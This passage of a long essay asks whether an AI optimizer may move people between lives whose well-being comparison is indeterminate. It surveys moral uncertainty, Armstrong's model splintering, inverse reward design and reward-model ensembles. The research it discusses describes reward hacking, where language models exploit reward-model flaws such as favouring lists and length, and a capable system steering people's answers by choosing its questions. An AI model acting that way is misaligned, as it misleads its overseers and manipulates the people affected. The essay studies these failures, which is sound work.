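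The claim that no fact settles whether B is better than A resembles nihilism about a single comparison. Suppose a system is 90 percent confident in that claim and divides the rest equally between the view that well-being consists entirely in felt experience and the view that it consists entirely in relationships and agency. Suppose also that a point on either scale is worth the same. If the 90 percent contributes nothing to the calculation, the expected advantage of B over A is 0.05 × 30 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.5, and that of E over A is 0.05 × 40 − 0.05 × 140 = −5. Raising the 90 percent to 99 percent shrinks both numbers but changes neither sign. The licence therefore never takes effect, because a system could ignore the possibility of a real loss only if it were completely certain of the indeterminacy.

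The same calculation counts against E but slightly in favour of B. Our fallibility is a reason to take hidden facts seriously, but some of those facts might favour moving. To use fallibility against B, a defender of precaution has to argue that the hidden fact is more likely to favour A, or that harms count for more than benefits. There is some reason to think the hidden fact favours A when an optimizer has chosen the life on offer. A system that maximizes felt experience will tend to sacrifice whatever its measure omits, so if something outside the measure matters, the lives it selects are likely to have too little of it.

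MacAskill (2013) criticises Ross's argument in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, pointing out that it relies on roughly the principle that you should choose X over Y if some theories you take seriously favour X and none favours Y. This principle can lead in a circle when you take three theories with gaps seriously. On one, X is better than Y and Z can't be compared with either. On another, Y is better than Z and X can't be compared with either. On the last, Z is better than X and Y can't be compared with either. Under the principle, you should choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Combining nihilism with one ordinary theory never produces such a circle, because nihilism's gaps cover every comparison, but theories with gaps in only some comparisons can.

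MacAskill also argues that gaps are infectious. If one theory leaves the difference in value between two options undefined, any average that includes that theory is undefined too, however small its share. The calculation in the example needed the 90 percent to contribute zero, but on this argument it would contribute no number. Working out what each view permits before combining the results avoids this problem. A view on which no fact settles the choice between A and B would permit either, so the choice would depend on the other views.

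The analogy with nihilism is also imperfect. A nihilist thinks there are no reasons for or against either option, but someone who thinks the comparison between A and B is indeterminate still believes that B's delight counts in its favour and its shallow attachments count against it. Similarly, there may be good reasons to become a lawyer and good reasons to become a clarinettist, but no fact about how to weigh them. Ross's argument therefore applies only partly to local gaps. It shows that "probably no fact" doesn't imply "nothing to lose", but the opposing reasons remain even if there is no fact about how to weigh them.

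There are two further difficulties with the numbers. First, comparing gains on one theory with losses on another requires a common unit. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that theories ascribe different amounts of the same underlying quantity, somewhat as two possible worlds might contain objects of different mass. They think that for any moral theory there is another with the same structure on which everything matters, say, ten times as much. A system would therefore have to spread its confidence over many exchange rates, including some on which E's loss is tiny. Second, Williams thinks that uncertainty about values, unlike uncertainty about ordinary facts, makes no difference to what one ought to do. If he is right, doubt about whether hedonism is true gives a system no reason for caution. But he also leans towards treating the doubt produced by vague moral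 concepts as factual if vague words have hidden sharp boundaries, though he admits that he knows of no compelling argument either way.

### A precedent for excluding the middle

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza propose a similar precautionary rule for a different problem. They advise designers to avoid creating AI systems whose moral status, meaning how much they matter morally in their own right, is unclear. Their reason is close to Alexander's point about extreme cases. People's moral intuitions and theories developed in a world without AI, and they might break down when applied to the strange minds that engineers could build.

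They call this rule the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle. Schwitzgebel (2023) defends it in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* by arguing that people may give a system fewer or more rights than it deserves, and that either error is likely to do serious moral harm. His more recent essay *Debatable AI Persons* describes the harm of giving too few rights. If people treated such systems as property, they could delete, monitor and modify them at will, and if the systems were in fact persons, this would be the moral equivalent of slavery and murder, perhaps on a massive scale. Granting full rights to any system that might deserve them avoids this, but people could then make real sacrifices for machines that have no interests.

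Better science might eventually show which error people are making, but there is little sign of that yet. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong emphasise in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that we don't know what consciousness is, which things have it, how to test for it, or what follows from it ethically. The policy avoids the choice between the two errors by preventing the doubtful systems from being built. In a later version, Schwitzgebel asks developers either to build systems that are clearly non-conscious artifacts or to "go all the way" to systems that clearly deserve moral consideration. The equivalent for human lives would be to allow A and D but not B.

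The policy can be more or less strict. Schwitzgebel finds violations especially troubling when some well-informed experts reasonably place a system far below human beings and others reasonably place it close to them. A graded rule for human lives would likewise be strict about E, where the readings are far apart, and more relaxed about B.

Excluding the middle has practical problems. Developers may not notice when a system enters it, and they may have to build systems that debatably deserve rights before they can build one that clearly does. A person might similarly have to live through something like B before reaching something like D. *Debatable AI Persons* considers how to treat such systems if people build them anyway, and the options it covers are full rights, no rights, animal-like rights, patchy rights, and rights in proportion to how likely a system is to deserve them. Building these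 systems would also create a conflict with safety. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that a morally acceptable course of AI development should avoid both unaligned systems that threaten humanity and the mistreatment of systems that merit moral consideration. Monitoring and modifying a system may help to avoid the threat to humanity, but may also be mistreatment if the system is a person.

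The policy is a much better precedent for caution when the facts are unknown than when there is no fact to know. If no fact settles whether a system deserves rights, people cannot give it too few or too many. The drawbacks of waiting are also more serious for human lives than for AI systems, because a person left in A already exists and may be missing a better life, while a system that nobody builds loses nothing.

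### Whether precaution rules out every option

An obvious objection to the precautionary argument is that it forbids staying as well as moving. Someone left in A has less felt experience than they would have in B, so on one reading they are worse off in A. If one unfavourable reading is enough to rule out B, one is enough to rule out A too, and the system may neither move the person nor leave them where they are.

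Williams considers theories of choice that have this result. On one of them, an act is permissible only if it is true that it is permissible, and this is true of neither act when the matter is indeterminate. He rejects such theories because a theory of choice is meant to give people advice they can follow, and they can follow "do either" but not "do neither."

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a similar breakdown in decisions under moral uncertainty. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99 percent sure that utilitarianism is true, which favors the lie, but he gives 1 percent credence to a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. If absolute wrongness counts as infinitely bad, the 1 percent outweighs everything else and Doug must let ten people die, which is absurd. He should also have some credence in a view on which it is absolutely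 wrong not to save them. Every option then has an expected value of minus infinity, and the method gives no answer. Ross suggested either accepting the counterintuitive result or giving such extreme theories at most infinitesimal credence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both suggestions, and they think no one can reasonably be that certain that Kant was wrong.

The simplest way for a defender of precaution to avoid this is to apply the rule only to what the system brings about. The rule then permits leaving someone in A, because that does not make them worse off than they were. This works only if the duty not to make people worse off is stricter than the duty to improve their lives, and only if the system can leave the person alone. A system that already manages someone's medication may have to choose between two treatments, one leading to a life like A and the other to a life like B.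 The restriction also favours whatever life people already have, which needs a separate defence.

The system could also compare how bad each option is on its least favourable reading. Doug's problem arises because the losses are infinite and almost any theory deserves a little credence. The losses in the examples here are finite, and admissible readings have to fit settled usage, which excludes many eccentric ones. The system could follow a rule such as "avoid any life that is bad on some admissible reading if a life that is good on all of them is available". This rule excludes E and permits A, so it does not lead to paralysis. But it also permits B, which scores 90 and 40. Unequal stakes can justify a firm rule against lives like E, but excluding B still requires the claim that making someone worse off is more serious than failing to make them better off.

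Finally, an optimizer will rarely have to choose only between A and B. Suppose it can also offer a life that scores 70 on felt experience and 65 on relationships and agency. This life is better than A on both readings, so recognizing the improvement doesn't require settling an indeterminate comparison. It also avoids the odd result of Williams's theory about moving someone halfway to B, because it is the best of the three lives on the second reading. With this option available, only staying in A is definitely a mistake. Some AI researchers have tried to build systems that search for good options while remaining close to familiar ones. But an optimizer that keeps making clear improvements will eventually reach lives where any further gain on one reading means a loss on the other, and the precautionary argument then implies that it should stop.

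## How AI systems have been designed to hold back in unfamiliar cases

To follow the precautionary argument, an AI system has to notice when it is leaving the clear region and respond. Since at least 2017, AI researchers have worked on the closely related problem of how a system should handle situations its designers did not foresee when they set its goal. The researchers usually assume that the designers wanted something definite and failed to express it. When well-being is indeterminate, by contrast, the concept itself doesn't settle the answer, but many of the methods still work on lives A, B and D, at least in theory.

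### Goals whose concepts break down

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the underlying problem "model splintering." It happens when features and concepts that work in one model of the world break down in the move to another. If a system's goal depends on those concepts, the goal breaks down too, which he calls "value splintering."

Like Scott Alexander, Armstrong thinks that most descriptive words, including "happiness", stand for bundles of features that usually occur together. In one of his examples, an AI system talks to people, who then click a button to say whether they are happy with the conversation. The clicks define its goal. Later the system starts to detect smiles, and finds that people who click "happy" nearly always smile. Its goal could now be clicks or smiles, but this makes no practical difference while the two occur together. The goal splinters only when the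 system meets cases where clicks and smiles don't match, such as a smiling person who leaves without clicking or a bored person who clicks at random.

Splintering can happen when new cases arise in the world, when the system's own model changes to include features it used to ignore, or when the system itself acts. Armstrong imagines a system rewarded for enforcing the law. The law is fixed during training, but a powerful enough system could change the law to make it easier to enforce. He suggests extra caution in such cases. An optimizer that creates Life B is in the same position, because its own action breaks the usual link between delight and close relationships.

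Armstrong also gives a more formal account, in which a goal splinters when the natural ways of carrying it over to a new model disagree. Suppose a system has learned to count red objects, and every red object it has seen was a cube. Once its model includes shape, "count the red objects" and "count the cubes" both reproduce all its earlier scores, but they conflict when it meets a red egg. A contrived rule such as "count the red objects except this one" also reproduces the earlier scores, so Armstrong considers only natural versions of the goal, with "natural" resting on a rough idea of simplicity. These natural versions play much the same role as admissible readings of well-being.

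But versions of a goal can disagree for two reasons, and Armstrong thinks a system should tell them apart. Sometimes people have preferences that they have not expressed in enough detail, and the system needs to ask them. For example, if nobody has told it that people hate having their diaries read, it can find out by asking. At other times people's preferences are "fundamentally underdefined", so asking is not enough and the system has to find some way to resolve the ambiguity. If well-informed people have no settled view on whether Life B is better than Life A, they will still give an answer if asked, but they will be making a new decision rather than reporting what they already thought.

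Asking people also becomes less informative as the system becomes more capable. Armstrong points out that a system might be able to predict that people would favour one goal if asked one honest-looking question and a different goal if asked another. It could then choose its own goal by choosing the question. He suggests giving the system examples of manipulative and honest questions, but concedes that a capable enough system could steer people's judgments about those examples too.

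Armstrong argues that a system should be conservative when its goal splinters, and very conservative when it splinters badly. Other cautious designs have a setting for how cautious to be. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of ordinary actions, and its designers have to choose the fraction. Armstrong objects that such settings give little guidance about how much caution a situation needs.

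He proposes measuring this by comparing two numbers. The first is the average of the best scores the system could get on each version of the goal if it pursued only that version. The second is the best average it could get with a single choice. The bigger the difference, the less compatible the versions are. Suppose the two readings of well-being have equal weight and only A and B are available. Pursuing felt experience alone gives 90, and pursuing relationships and agency alone gives 60, for an average of 75. The best single choice is B, which averages 65, so the difference is 10. If D is also available, it is best on both readings and the difference is zero. The measure therefore gives no warning about D, even though D is as unprecedented as B. This calculation assumes that a point on one scale is worth a point on the other.

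Armstrong also thinks designers can avoid some ambiguities. For example, they don't have to work out how to treat a race of beings engineered to want slavery if nobody creates one. Schwitzgebel and Garza's policy of excluding the middle rests on much the same reasoning.

### Treating a stated goal as evidence

Robots can act on a similar idea. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, and tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which the formula doesn't penalise because Alice never thought of it. A robot that follows the formula literally may drive into it.

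Their method treats the formula as evidence about what Alice wanted:

1. The robot assumes that Alice wrote a formula that works well on the maps she had in mind. The probability that she would write a given formula is proportional to exp(*βV*), where *V* is how good the resulting behaviour on those maps would be by her true standards, and *β* represents how skilled she is at writing formulas.
2. The robot works backwards from the formula to the standards she might have had. Standards that punish lava, ignore it or reward it would all have led to the same behaviour on maps without lava, so the formula gives no reason to prefer one over another.
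3. The robot draws a sample of these possible standards and picks the route that does best under whichever standard is least favourable to it. Some of the standards punish lava heavily, so it goes around.

The caution comes from the last step. If the robot instead maximized the average over the possible standards, it would act as if it were following a single average standard, however uncertain it was.

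The researchers tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. In the harder tests, the robot had 50 noisy measurements of each square instead of a direct indicator of its terrain. The designer's formula gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and in one version the researchers fitted a linear predictor of these rewards to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. The robot that treated the formula as evidence entered lava less often than the one that followed it literally. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted squares into the three familiar types, because the classifier had a good chance of labelling some lava as a target.

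Another test more closely resembles the comparison between B and D. The robots had two sensors that always agreed during training, but on some squares of the test maps, one sensor indicated the target and the other indicated grass. The literal robot might drive to one of these squares if it was nearer, while the cautious robot went to a square that both sensors identified as the target. If felt experience and relationships are like two sensors that usually agree in ordinary lives, B triggers only one and D triggers both.

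The method would still keep people out of D. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids lava for this reason will also avoid a giant pot of gold, because some of the standards it considers penalize anything new. A system that used admissible readings instead of these standards could allow D, since a reading that penalized mere novelty would probably not be admissible. Whether the system avoids all novelty or only indeterminate comparisons therefore depends on the list of candidates. The method also works badly unless the list includes something close to Alice's true standard. An indeterminate comparison has no true standard, so the follow-up questions to the designer that the researchers hoped would solve the pot-of-gold problem could not uncover one.

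The choice of zero point can change what a robot does when it plans for the worst case, though it makes no difference to a robot that maximizes an average. If the designers set the score of one option to zero on every standard, a cautious robot choosing between that option and another will take the other only if it scores better on every standard. The researchers tried several zero points. If zero is the robot's starting position, the robot stays put when it is very unsure. If zero is the average behaviour from training, the robot tends towards behaviour like that seen in training. The training average worked best in their preliminary comparison, which they attributed to the similarity between the training and test maps.

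The choice of zero point has moral consequences when the options are human lives. If the zero point is a person's current life, someone in A would turn down B, which is worse on one reading, but would accept D. Someone already in B would stay there for the same reason. If the zero point for everyone is a typical past life like A, the worst-case rule still keeps the first person in A but moves the second from B to A. Both designs look cautious, but the second can move people out of their current lives into more familiar ones.

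### Asking several models

Developers of language models face a version of Alice's problem. They collect people's judgments about which of two responses is better, train a reward model to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model mistakenly scores longer answers higher, the language model may learn to write longer answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimization.

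One defence is to train several reward models separately, as an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) described conservative ways of using ensembles as "highly effective". Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reported more mixed results in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). For each of three tasks and several model sizes, they built 25 reward models by combining five separate pretraining runs, in which a model first learns from a large body of text, with five rounds of further training on the task. On ordinary test examples the models were almost equally accurate. The largest models in the ensembles, for example, correctly predicted about 71.4 percent of preferences between summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses,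 they picked different ones more than half the time, much as the two children in Alexander's story learned different rules for the same word.

Combining the models led to better summaries, as rated by a larger reward model. Summaries chosen by an ensemble of five separately pretrained models beat the original system's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3 percent for the average single model.

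Eisenstein and colleagues also found a problem with zero points. A reward model trained only on comparisons learns differences between scores, so adding 100 points to the score of every response to a question changes none of its predictions. The lowest score in an ensemble may then come from whichever model has the lowest starting point. They solved this by adding a term to the training that pulls scores towards zero. Readings of well-being that people learn only by comparing lives have the same problem, because the comparisons don't fix a zero point or even a unit.

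### The conservative mix

Armstrong suggests another way to combine rival goals. If a powerful system learns from videos of happy people, its examples fit both the goal of making people happy and the goal of making videos of happy people. He proposes that the system maximize log(*R*₁) + log(*R*₂), where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the scores on the two goals. Because a logarithm falls steeply near zero, the system can't easily make up for neglecting one goal by doing extremely well on the other. Armstrong expects this system to produce many videos, but also many happy people.

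Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the scores, so the mix is easy to compare with a worst-case rule, which ranks each life by its lower score. The table also shows the effect of halving the unit used to measure relationships and agency, which doubles every score on that scale.

| Life | Lower score | Product | Lower score after doubling | Product after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
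| A (60 and 60) | 60 | 3,600 | 60 | 7,200 |
| B (90 and 40) | 40 | 3,600 | 80 | 7,200 |
| D (95 and 80) | 80 | 7,600 | 95 | 15,200 |

The worst-case rule keeps someone in A when B is the only alternative, while the log mix ties A with B. Both rules prefer D. Doubling the second scale gives A scores of 60 and 120 and B scores of 90 and 80, so the worst-case rule now prefers B even though the lives themselves haven't changed. The log mix still ranks the lives in the same order, because doubling a scale adds log 2 to every life's total.

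The log mix depends on the zero point, though. Subtracting 30 from every score makes A's product 900 and B's 600, so A wins. Adding 100 makes A's product 25,600 and B's 26,600, so B wins. A designer who uses the mix needs to know which life is neutral on each reading. For felt experience this could be a life whose pleasures and pains balance, but it is much less clear what a neutral amount of friendship and agency would be. The mix can't include life E, which has a score of −80, because negative numbers don't have real logarithms. The designer would have to exclude it by a separate rule.

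The log mix is also less conservative than its name suggests. It ranks lives precisely, so it is another exact measure of well-being, though the rate at which it trades one scale against the other varies from life to life. It treats A and B as exactly equal rather than indeterminate, since improving A to 61 on both scales, for a product of 3,721, is enough to break the tie. It would also move someone from A to a life that scores 100 and 37, because the product is 3,700, even though the person would lose 23 points on relationships and agency.

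*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that several of the standard rules are versions of a single formula. The paper treats the scores from an ensemble as a range of possible rewards. An imagined adversary can shift probability towards the low ones but incurs a penalty, set by a number *β*, for doing so. The resulting score is −*β* log(average of e^(−*r*/*β*)), where *r* stands for each model's score. This approaches the ordinary average as *β* becomes very large and the worst-case score as *β* approaches zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the average minus the variance divided by 2*β*, which explains a popular rule that penalizes disagreement among the models.

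If the two readings are given equal weight, this formula ranks A above B when *β* is below about 61 and B above A when it is higher. The choice depends on how cautious *β* is set to be, and Armstrong thought such a setting gave designers too little guidance. In language-model training, Hahami and colleagues tie *β* to the existing penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour, but there is no equivalent penalty for well-being.

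The rule that penalizes disagreement can choose an option that every model rates as worse. Suppose a designer subtracts half the variance from the average. D's scores of 95 and 80 average 87.5, and their variance is 56.25, so D ends up with about 59.4. A has no disagreement and keeps its 60, so the system leaves people in A even though D is better on both readings. The full formula never makes this mistake, because it always prefers an option that is better according to every model. Hahami and colleagues note that the penalty can push a score below the lowest one in the ensemble, which nothing in the ensemble justifies. They still recommend the penalty as a default for small ensembles, where there are too few scores to estimate much beyond an average and a rough variance. Their paper is theoretical, and the argument for this default depends on the scores roughly following a bell curve.

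### When the models agree too easily

All these methods rely on some form of disagreement, and disagreement between trained models mostly reflects missing data. Models can disagree about a case on which people have a settled view that nobody recorded, such as lava, which any engineer would have told the robot to avoid. A more worrying problem is that models can agree about a case on which people have no settled view.

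Eisenstein and colleagues found several cases in which every model in an ensemble rewarded the same flaw. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8 percent in the data that people had judged. Summaries doubled in length when the training rewarded quality, and lost most of their numerical detail when it rewarded factual accuracy. According to the researchers, ensembles capture uncertainty well in close calls but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same mistaken way. An unprecedented life is far from any data about well-being, so five reward models could all give B a high score with little disagreement.

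Data can hide disagreement between people as well. Hahami and colleagues point out that a standard way of training reward models turns a 51 percent preference and a 99 percent preference into the same label. If 51 people in 100 preferred B to A, every model trained on the majority's verdict would learn only that B is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, warns that where disagreement is meaningful, averaging labels can erase the structure that matters most, and recommends inspecting disagreement instead of treating it as noise. Keeping the 51 percent figure would help, but it would not show whether people disagreed because they lacked information or because there was no fact to know.

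The most general result, proved by Afrin and Shihab (2026) in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, is that detecting an error shared by all the judges takes outside evidence or further assumptions. They write each judge's score as the true quality of a response plus an error, part of which all the judges may share. Adding some amount to the true quality and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every score unchanged, and so every disagreement between judges. If five models give B a score of 90, no one can tell from the scores alone whether B is a life worth 90 or a life worth 60 that all five overrate by 30.

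Their experiments show how much judges can overlap. In one audit, four judges were equivalent to only about one and a half independent ones. In another, five judges picked the best of up to 32 attempts at school mathematics problems. Together they picked correctly about 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge, and more elaborate ways of combining them did not reliably beat a plain average. This test was small, with 120 problems in the final comparison and a weak model that solved only 3 percent of items, so it doesn't establish how ensembles behave in general.

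Searching more candidates also makes the judges' shared errors more dangerous. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on how much the judges overrate the winning response, on average. The part of the limit that comes from search grows with the square root of log *K*, where *K* is the number of candidates, so it roughly doubles when *K* goes from 32 to a million. An optimizer that searches a vast number of possible lives would therefore have more chances to find one that its judges wrongly agree about.

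On mathematics problems, the ensemble can be checked against the correct answer. For open-ended questions, Afrin and Shihab needed another outside check, so they compared two additional judges from different model families. The two judges' rankings were slightly negatively correlated (−0.21), compared with a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems. Indeterminate comparisons between lives are harder still, because there is no correct answer for an outside judge to approximate.

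Other recent work tries to build in caution from the start. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that a separate pessimism score could pick out responses that earned high rewards by exploiting accidental patterns in the training data. The score also identified well-formatted responses that the reward model had given low scores only because they departed from its usual style. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a system to tell B from D, although the paper's distinction is between good and bad responses to a task, on which people mostly agree.

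Caution in training might also backfire. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly the training kept it close to its original behaviour, and then trained it further against three reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose with conservatism, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. But three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The researchers also misread their measure, which subtracts true performance from the reward model's score. They took a negative result to mean that the reward model overestimates performance, when it means that the reward model underestimates it. This evidence is too weak to show that cautious training causes reward hacking.

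Deliberately building in disagreement may be a better answer to false agreement. Armstrong describes a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was really detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. He wants systems to produce both classifiers and then ask which one people meant. A designer could likewise build one model of well-being around felt experience and another around relationships and agency, instead of hoping that random differences between training runs will produce them. The models would then disagree about B because they were built on different readings of well-being. But someone would still have to decide which readings to include, and the models would not cover any that everyone forgot.

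### Anthropic's published rules

Some developers also give their models written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. It says humanity doesn't need to get everything about the transition to powerful AI right, "but we do need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes". According to Fortune (2026), the company says the document reflects its current thinking and will change.

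In *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, the Substack writer rickmossart quotes passages that treat ethics as an open inquiry, like unresolved questions in physics or mathematics. The passages also suggest that Claude can aim for "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". He would have liked firmer guidance for a system that already has so much influence.

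Calibrated uncertainty suits questions that have answers. Someone is well calibrated if the claims they hold with 70 percent confidence turn out to be true about 70 percent of the time. If no fact settles whether B is better than A, the claim that it is better will never turn out to be true or false, so confidence in it can't be calibrated. Avoiding irrecoverable mistakes has a similar problem, because moving someone permanently into B is a mistake on one reading and an improvement on the other. A rule against irrecoverable *bets* on open ethical questions would fit better, since a system can recognise that it is betting on a contested reading without first deciding whether that reading is wrong. It would rule out a permanent move to B but allow a trial that the person could end. The sentence about mistakes comes close to such a rule, but it is about humanity's transition to powerful AI,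 and applying it to one person's life is an inference.

The constitution also places safety, meaning not undermining people's legitimate efforts to oversee and correct the model, ahead of broader ethical values. A Claude model convinced that B was the better life would still have to let those people stop it from moving anyone there.

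## The case that the person affected should decide

The people who can overrule an AI model are usually its developers and operators, and they may not include the person whose life the model would change. The third view in this dispute is that this person should choose between Life A and Life B. An indeterminate comparison doesn't settle whether the move is permissible, but it removes an optimizer's usual reason for changing someone's life, so the choice should be left to the person who has to live with it.

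### The missing justification

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim without asking her, because the operation is better for her than bleeding to death. If she is stable, and no fact settles whether she would be better off with the operation, the surgeon no longer has that justification and should wait until she wakes up and can decide. The argument about AI systems is that they should likewise let a person decide when no fact settles whether she would be better off in a new life.

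1. Making a large change to someone's life without their agreement needs a justification.
2. The usual justification is that the change is better for them.
3. If the comparison between the old life and the new one is indeterminate, it isn't true that the change is better for them.
4. So, unless there is some other justification, the change needs their agreement.

Defenders of the licence permit the move because the person's well-being gives no reason against it. On the third view, the system needs a reason in favour of moving the person, and by the argument from symmetry their well-being gives no such reason either. Consequentialists who see no moral difference between changing someone's life and leaving it alone will reject step 1.

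The argument also counts against a strict precautionary rule. If someone asks for B, a system can't refuse on the ground that B is worse for them, because that isn't true either.

People who think nobody may ever change a competent adult's life without consent don't need this argument, since to them it makes no difference whether B is better. The argument works against more paternalistic people, who would let a system overrule someone when the benefit is clear. Even they have to reject a forced move to B, because B is not determinately better than A. But the argument doesn't rule out a forced move to Life D, which is determinately better than A, so anyone who objects to that has to appeal to rights. It also doesn't settle cases where the affected person can't decide, such as a baby or someone with advanced dementia.

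If it is indeterminate which of two lives is better for someone, the case for letting that person decide has to explain why a coin toss wouldn't do as well. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein mention two possible reasons for treating people's own judgments as authoritative. Doing so respects those judgments, and it may promote welfare, because people are uniquely placed to know whether their choices make them better off. The second reason fails here, because there is no fact to know about which life is better. That leaves the first, and it is not obvious why a judgment that can't be correct deserves respect.

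### How commitment creates reasons

In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang (2017) imagines someone choosing between a career in philosophy, which offers intellectual excitement, and one in law, which offers financial security. Neither career is better for her, but they aren't equal either. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are similar in overall value but very different in kind, like lemon sorbet and apple pie.

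Standard accounts of rational choice recognise only what Chang calls given reasons, which come from facts outside the person's will. When given reasons are on a par, Chang thinks, people can create new ones. Someone choosing between philosophy and law can put her will behind the excitement of philosophy, much as people commit themselves to a spouse or a cause. She may then have most reason to become a philosopher, while someone with the same options who commits herself to security may have most reason to become a lawyer. A person may instead drift into a career because it is the easiest path or would please her parents.

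Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't need anyone else to recognize it, and the person can undo it a moment later, although she may already have done things that are hard to reverse, such as getting married. Given reasons also limit what commitment can do. For example, nobody can give herself a reason to murder someone by committing to it.

On this account, a person in A who commits herself to a life of delight gains a reason to move to B, and one who commits herself to her friends gains a reason to stay. An optimizer can't give her such a reason, because it has to come from her own will. If the optimizer moves her without asking, she hasn't even drifted into B, since drifting is still a choice. Her judgment deserves respect because it helps make one option the right one for her.

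However, Chang doesn't think that hard choices are cases of indeterminacy in Broome's sense, so she might well reject applying her theory to A and B. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* she argues that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation, whereas stipulating that investment banking is a better career than interior design leaves the question as open as before. Her opponents explain this by people's unease when the stakes are high, but Chang replies that the question stays open whatever anyone feels about it.

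Chang's other argument concerns the series of choices that Elson calls value-pumping. On a vagueness account, someone who chooses design over banking and then gives up design for the same banking job without its bonus must have made a mistake, because no single way of making "better career" precise supports both choices. Chang thinks this person need not have made any mistake, and that the purpose of hard choices is to give people the freedom to change direction at some loss. Her view is more permissive than the restriction on later choices that Elson criticised.

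A defender of the third view does not need to appeal to parity. On a vagueness account, the person could adopt one admissible reading of well-being as her own. If she adopts the felt-experience reading, she moves to B and later refuses the worsened version of A, which scores 59 on both scales. If she adopts the relationships reading, she never leaves A. As long as she keeps to her reading, no series of offers can leave her in the worsened life. Chang's account gives her more freedom but makes her easier to exploit when an AI system chooses the order of the offers. However, the vagueness version lacks Chang's explanation of why the person's choice of reading should count for more than the system's, and its defender can say only that it is her life.

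### Whether AI agents can recognise a hard choice

An AI system can leave a choice to someone only if it recognises that the choice is hard. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current agents can neither recognise hard choices nor resolve them.

Designers usually handle several objectives in one of two ways. One is to combine them into a weighted sum, as a self-driving car's planning software combines safety, comfort and progress into a single score. Any option is then rated better than, worse than or equal to any other. The other is to list the options that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. A and B would both be on the list, but so would A and the terrible Life E. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The choice is easy, even though neither option is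 better on every objective. The list also can't distinguish hard choices from ties. Nor can measures of how evenly a model divides its probabilities, because an even split may reflect ignorance or equality.

Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently, and letting it form a preference only when they all agree. Language-model developers combine the scores of several reward models to estimate quality better, but Wang assumes that no correct set of weights exists and so treats disagreement between the models as the sign of a hard choice. Two models might disagree because one puts 30 percent of the weight on felt experience and the other 60 percent, with the rest on relationships and agency.

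| Life | Score at 30 percent | Score at 60 percent | Verdict compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | |
| B | 55 | 70 | Hard choice |
| D | 84.5 | 89 | Better |
| E | −26 | 28 | Worse |

Raising A to 61 on both scales doesn't end the disagreement over B, so the method distinguishes hard choices from ties. But a third model that put 80 percent of the weight on felt experience would score E at 64, making E a hard choice too. Whoever sets the range of weights therefore decides which lives the system leaves for people to choose. Wang proposes the idea as a concept and has not tested it.

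The argument is weaker for language models, which don't calculate a weighted sum over the options. Wang accepts that a language model could in principle learn to label the choices that people find hard, but doubts that the data would be good enough. If someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, the record doesn't show whether she preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and reasoned her way to a preference. This is a reason for doubt, not a measurement of how well models do. Besides, a system that leaves the decision to the person doesn't have to find the choice hard itself, as long as it labels hard choices accurately enough to ask at the right times.

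Wang says that an agent resolves a hard choice by deliberating in a way that changes the agent itself, so that it forms a preference it lacked before. Sartre's student, for example, could remake himself by deciding to fight. Wang knows of no technique that lets an AI agent revise its objectives in this way, because even self-modifying systems follow learning procedures that humans set for human purposes. Wang is also unsure that anyone should want such a technique, since an agent that could change its own objectives might drift away from ours. Even if the technique existed, it is hard to see how a change in an AI's priorities could give a person in A a reason to move to B.

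The AI could instead ask a human to decide. Wang objects that this is sometimes impractical, since a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to the driver would be pointless and dangerous. That objection hardly applies to moving someone between lives, which is rare and need not be quick. A more serious problem is that the human who checks an agent's decisions may be a company supervisor, whereas on the third view the person who would live in B must decide.

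### People as authors of their own flourishing

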